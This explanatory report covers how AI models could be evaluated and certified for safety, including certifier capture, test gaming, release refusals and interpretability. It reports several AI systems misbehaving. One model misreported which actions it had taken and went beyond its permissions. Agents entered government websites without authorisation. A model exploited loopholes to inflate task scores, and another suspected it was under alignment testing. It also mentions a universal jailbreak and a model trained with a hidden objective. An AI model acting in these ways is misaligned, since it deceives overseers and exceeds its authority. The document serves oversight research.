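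Wording is part of the remedy. A certifier could keep the word "safe" out of the certificate, put the exclusions on the first page, and forbid developers to advertise the certificate without stating its scope. These measures would help professional buyers, who have a reason to read the document, but I expect they would help the public much less.

 The public will mostly see a badge.

Certifiers can also get too close to the companies they check. The American aviation regulator approves engineers employed by manufacturers to do much of its checking. In 2011, Rushby thought this was defensible because insiders know their systems better and the regulator can oversee more work. After the 737 MAX crashes, a congressional investigation concluded that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest at Boeing. But using outside inspectors isn't enough on its own. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland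 approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance and didn't test the implants.

Better rules can reduce capture. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI scheme could adopt all three measures from the start.

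Developers will also train their models to pass the tests. This isn't always bad, since OpenAI found that models which improved on tests built from real failures also behaved more safely in use. It becomes a problem when training raises a model's scores without making its behaviour safer. Certifiers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, but then results from different years may not be comparable.

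Fixing a standard too early also makes its tests hard to replace safely, as Rushby illustrates with an example from aviation. For the most critical software, engineers have to base their tests on the requirements, and those tests must exercise the program's decisions very thoroughly. Besides ensuring thorough testing, this rule forces companies to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement explains. A company that substituted a cleverer test might still test thoroughly but lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing, because the guidelines don't state what each objective is for. AI certifiers should write down the purpose of every test, so that they can replace it when it stops serving that purpose. They should also allow other methods. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), for example, accepts the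 aviation guidelines as one way to comply but not the only one.

### Refusing a release: GPT-6.1 Astra

Evaluations can justify withholding a model even when they aren't good enough to support a safety certificate. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous model about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It was also worse than that model at staying within its permissions, because it continued without asking the user and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

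OpenAI needed only good reason to think the model was worse than one it already had, which didn't require knowing how often the model would deceive people in real use. Many of the faults in a test cancel out in such a comparison if they affect both models equally.

The costs of error also favour refusal. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost *L*, that holding back a safe one would cost *C*, and that the probability that the model is unsafe is *p*. Refusing is the better choice whenever

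*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer should refuse to release the model once *p* exceeds about 5%. Two clear regressions in behaviour can easily justify a *p* that high. To certify the model, a certifier would have to show that *p* was below 5%, which would require knowing how many dangers its tests miss.

The refusal may have been a false alarm, since OpenAI's November comparison suggests that agent safety tests are harsher than real use. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

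The models OpenAI does release are not necessarily safe. A model can be no worse than its predecessor and still be dangerous, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did badly in the British institute's scenarios. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it would apply the same standard if a competitor were ahead.

An independent body could take over that role before it was ready to certify anything. It would publish in advance which results count as a failure, test each new model against its predecessor, and block or publicly name the ones that fail. It wouldn't endorse the rest, but buyers would still be tempted to treat them as approved, so it would have to publish the dangers it hadn't tested for in each one.

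## What would evaluations have to achieve to support a full certificate?

A full certificate asserts that a system poses no unacceptable risk under stated conditions. Issuing one would require a mature science of evaluation, whereas a body that only refuses models can act on modest evidence. Several groups have tried to describe such a science.

Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals*, an essay from early 2024, uses aviation to illustrate how a field matures. In a nascent field, researchers explore and agree on little, as when aviation's pioneers were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly. In a maturing field, companies, academics and officials informally agree on good practice, but lawmakers can't yet base comprehensive rules on it. Apollo places aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone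 knows in advance what follows from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960, more than half a century after the first powered flight.

According to Apollo, evaluators in a mature field could state exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether the result would hold in other conditions. They could repeat the result, forecast how future systems would perform, and perhaps guarantee that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses. Evaluators in 2024 struggled even with repeatability. Apollo cites a study in which subtle changes to prompt formatting changed some open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points.

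A reader's comment on *We need a Science of Evals* objected to the comparison with aircraft because a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of the conditions an aircraft meets, whereas people use language models in far more varied circumstances. This variety is a serious problem for any guarantee about "normal use", because someone has to define normal use before sampling from it. It matters less for a certificate that covers one product and one purpose. The reader also noted that biologists can rarely set strict upper bounds either, yet governments still make policy about new viruses.

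Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, call for tests that track performance in real use, regular revision of those tests, and properly funded institutions to run them. Sometimes revision changes what testers measure. Car safety campaigns first concentrated on bad drivers, then on how well a car protects the people inside it, and later on pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if monitoring shows that the code an AI model writes works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it, testers should start measuring how readable the code is.

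That kind of correction requires reports from after release. In medicine, a public database of suspected vaccine reactions helped show that Covid-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, and regulators issued a warning and new dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Correction also requires money. In 2022, one run of HELM, a Stanford set of benchmarks, on 30 models took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips and cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies let the researchers use their models free.

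### Guidance for testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out some of this science in draft guidance on automated benchmarks, published in January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. It is voluntary, and NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that the draft concentrates on what models can do and should also cover how reliably they do it.

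In July, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Their *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, justify its connection to the real world, keep full logs, report uncertainty and read transcripts for signs of cheating. Its glossary describes a strict form of preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model.

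Like the AI Security Institute, the network wants evaluators to use different questions for tuning their prompts and for reporting results. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score, though it says large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. Splitting the questions leaves less evidence for the score. At those percentages, a benchmark of 500 questions would have at most 150 for the final score, and a model that failed all 150 could still succeed on 2% of similar tasks.

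The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or tendencies, uplift studies, or the interpretation of results. Automated benchmarks have therefore reached something like Apollo's maturing stage, but most of the tests that matter for severe harm have not. The network plans to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

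The British institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* sets separate rules for evaluations that outsiders build for the institute. The builders must show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one example of the task, and they must check the logs for technical failures. These checks catch broken tests, but a test that works may still measure the wrong thing.

No standard yet specifies which evaluation methods to use. NIST is preparing a first draft of a high-level standard for testing AI, but it doesn't expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST sought comments on a framework that helps organisations design their own assessments. The framework is useful for a company choosing a product, but two certifiers could follow it correctly and end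 up with different tests, so it doesn't give them a common basis for a verdict.

The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further. According to NAAIMES, it requires signatories to show that their evaluation results are sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. A company that signs the Code accepts the right aims but still has to find tests that meet them.

### Reporting and conduct

Outsiders can judge a test only if the developer describes it properly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Under the checklist, developers should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how they marked the answers and how people performed on the same test. They should also state which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous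 ability, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, and whether they committed to those conditions in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body should see it and attest to it in the report.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test could get full marks if it is reported well. STREAM is voluntary, and there is little evidence that developers have adopted it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports with the STREAM checklist, but developers published all three before the checklist existed.

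In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to specify the claim a test supports, the tools and computing budget, and their checks for distorted results. Such checks can change a result substantially. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a loophole. The playbook doesn't cover tests of a model's tendencies, which a full certificate would need.

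There are also standards for evaluators' conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published independence rules called AEF-1. In September, more than 100 people signed the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want companies to use several evaluators, who should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and never accept a payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's arrangements would probably fall short, because Anthropic can redact what METR publishes and Accenture makes money by helping customers adopt AI.

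Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is too weak. It checks whether evaluators currently work for a developer, but misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. A rule about payments can't fix this, though assigning evaluators centrally might. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as losing access.

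OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a certifier would need a fixed deadline so that the developer couldn't delay bad news indefinitely.

### Seven conditions

These proposals and the failures of current tests suggest seven conditions for a full certificate. An outsider could check whether each has been met.

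| Condition | Sign that it has been met | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit model of harm connects each risk to its tests | Outside experts can follow every step from a score to an injury, and each step has evidence behind it | The AI Security Institute's pathways to harm |
| Testers check stand-in tasks against real outcomes | Scores predict the results of more realistic trials for several generations of models | The 2025 laboratory trial with novices |
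| Testers know how often they miss a danger | They publish a miss rate, measured on dangers that someone else planted | Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective |
| A second laboratory can repeat the result | Two teams working separately nearly always reach the same verdict | Joint exercises by government institutes |
| Developers score their forecasts after release | They publish every forecast beside the real rate, including for severe failures | OpenAI's deployment simulation |
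| The certifier fixes the pass mark in advance | A dated public document states it, and nobody changes it after seeing results | China's numerical limits for chatbots |
| Monitoring can end the certificate | The certifier can show how long it takes to detect a failure and withdraw approval | California's restriction on Waymo |

The miss rate is probably the most important of these and the furthest from current practice. Suppose that before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the certifier wants a clean result to lower that chance to below 1%. The tests can then miss at most about 4% of such abilities. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to find 73 out of 73 planted abilities without knowing where they were. If they missed even one, they would need a larger trial.

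Anthropic has tried something similar on a very small scale. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. One model is far too few to estimate a miss rate, but repeating the exercise with 73 models would be possible, though expensive. It would be harder to establish whether planted dangers resemble those that arise by themselves.

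Agreement between laboratories can also mislead, because two careless laboratories that pass every model will always agree. The comparison therefore has to include models with known faults and test questions that developers have never seen. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on such questions, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, but it initially covers models that interpret images and doesn't test for dangerous abilities. Developers have made few promises to have their evaluations repeated. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to publishing material about its evaluations but doesn't require any third party to replicate them.

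A full certificate would require all seven conditions, because a serious failure in one can undo the others. For example, an accurate forecast of everyday faults does not protect against a weapon that nobody tested for, and a perfect test is useless if the certifier can lower the pass mark afterwards. Even if all seven conditions were met, an explicit model of harm would cover only harms that somebody had imagined. The certificate would depend on monitoring for the rest, and monitoring works only if society can survive the first failure.

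### Applying the conditions to cyber misuse

Cyber misuse, in which people use a model to attack computer systems, is relatively easy to evaluate. Testers can safely build a realistic target and can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model of harm | Partly met | Testers can simulate a whole attack on a network, but success in one area of cybersecurity is a poor guide to others |
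| Stand-ins checked against outcomes | Partly met | Models have broken into real companies, so their skills do transfer, but how much they help criminals is less clear |
| Known miss rate | Unmet | Scores still rise when testers spend more on computing |
| Repeatable results | Partly met | Institutes share testing software and have run joint exercises, but mainly on shared tests |
| Forecasts scored after release | Unmet | OpenAI's published forecasts concern ordinary misbehaviour, not attacks by users |
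| Pass mark fixed in advance | Partly met | Developers describe their thresholds in words, and the US government keeps its benchmark secret |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Partly met | Developers monitor misuse, and officials forced two models off the market in June, but under no published rule |

The clearest evidence that evaluations have an unknown miss rate comes from the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A certifier therefore can't treat the score at that budget as the model's limit.

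A better pass mark might be the cost of a successful attack, since attackers also have budgets. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. Suppose an agent finds a serious software flaw in only 2% of attempts, at $500 per attempt. Even so, each flaw would cost an average of $25,000, well below the $50,000 to $100,000 that such flaws can sell for. The certifier could require the cost to stay above a published figure for a specified kind of attacker. It would have to repeat the test as computing became cheaper, because an unchanged model could later fail.

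The product's safeguards should raise that cost, but they need testing under the same rule. OpenAI also reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The discovery justified a repair but didn't reveal how many similar methods remained, the number a certifier would most like to know.

This evidence doesn't justify a full certificate for cyber misuse today, but the two unmet conditions look easier to meet here than in biology. Researchers could plant known hacking skills in test models, and developers could forecast how often their monitors would catch attempted intrusions, then publish the outcome. Models with published weights are the exception, because nobody can withdraw the weights or monitor their use.

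### Can the science mature while models keep changing?

Aviation took about six decades to mature, and its aircraft changed slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so a careful trial can finish after the model it tested is out of date. Weidinger and colleagues complain that testers build static benchmarks that they expect to become much less useful within months.

The method of measurement is what has to mature, though. Early thermometers gave different readings until their makers found a reliable liquid to put in them, and people have since used thermometers on many things that didn't exist at the time. Frequent releases can even speed up calibration. A developer that releases a model every two months gets 30 chances in five years to compare its forecasts with what happened. With 10 years between generations, as in passenger aircraft, getting 30 chances would take 300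 years.

This works best for everyday failures, which are common enough to count after each release. For severe failures, a method may be reliable only for models similar to those testers calibrated it on. The next model may have a new capability, which is where the old tests are most likely to fail. More releases don't help if each new model is less like the ones testers understand.

A regulator could require recent evidence that the tests still predict realistic results, and delay the release of a much more capable model until that evidence is available. The 2025 laboratory trial was quick by the standards of medicine but slow for a product launch. So evaluations of some risks can be mature even while AI advances rapidly, but for the most severe risks, either realistic trials have to get faster or releases have to slow down.

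### Evidence from inside the model

Weidinger and colleagues favour treating AI systems as black boxes and studying how they behave in real settings. But behaviour is least informative when a model detects that it is being tested and has a reason to hide something.

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model had reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, so it didn't seem to underperform on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Someone who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

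Interpretability tools could provide evidence that a model's answers and written reasoning leave out. For example, researchers could suppress the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, rerun the test, and see whether the model behaves worse. That would help show whether newer Claude models behave well because of better training or because they recognise the tests. These tools might also detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't use.

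In Anthropic's experiment with the hidden objective, the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model ordinary queries. The result is a good argument for giving certifiers deeper access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour.

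In December 2026 Anthropic judged interpretability tools useful but not yet a primary line of defence. A complete explanation of a model might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which behavioural tests can't do. A tool that explains only part of a model can find a danger, but when it finds nothing, the certifier still needs to know how often it misses one. Testers would have to measure that rate on planted dangers, as they would for any other test.

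An imperfect tool could still be valuable as a second check. If behavioural tests miss one danger in ten and internal tests miss three in ten, the two together would miss only 3% of dangers, provided that their misses were unrelated. Their misses may well be less related than those of two behavioural tests, since a model that gives misleading answers doesn't necessarily disguise its internal activity. Nobody has established how far this holds, and it could stop holding if developers trained their models against the same tools, because training might teach a model to hide the signs of a danger without removing it. A certifier should therefore withhold some of its tools from developers.
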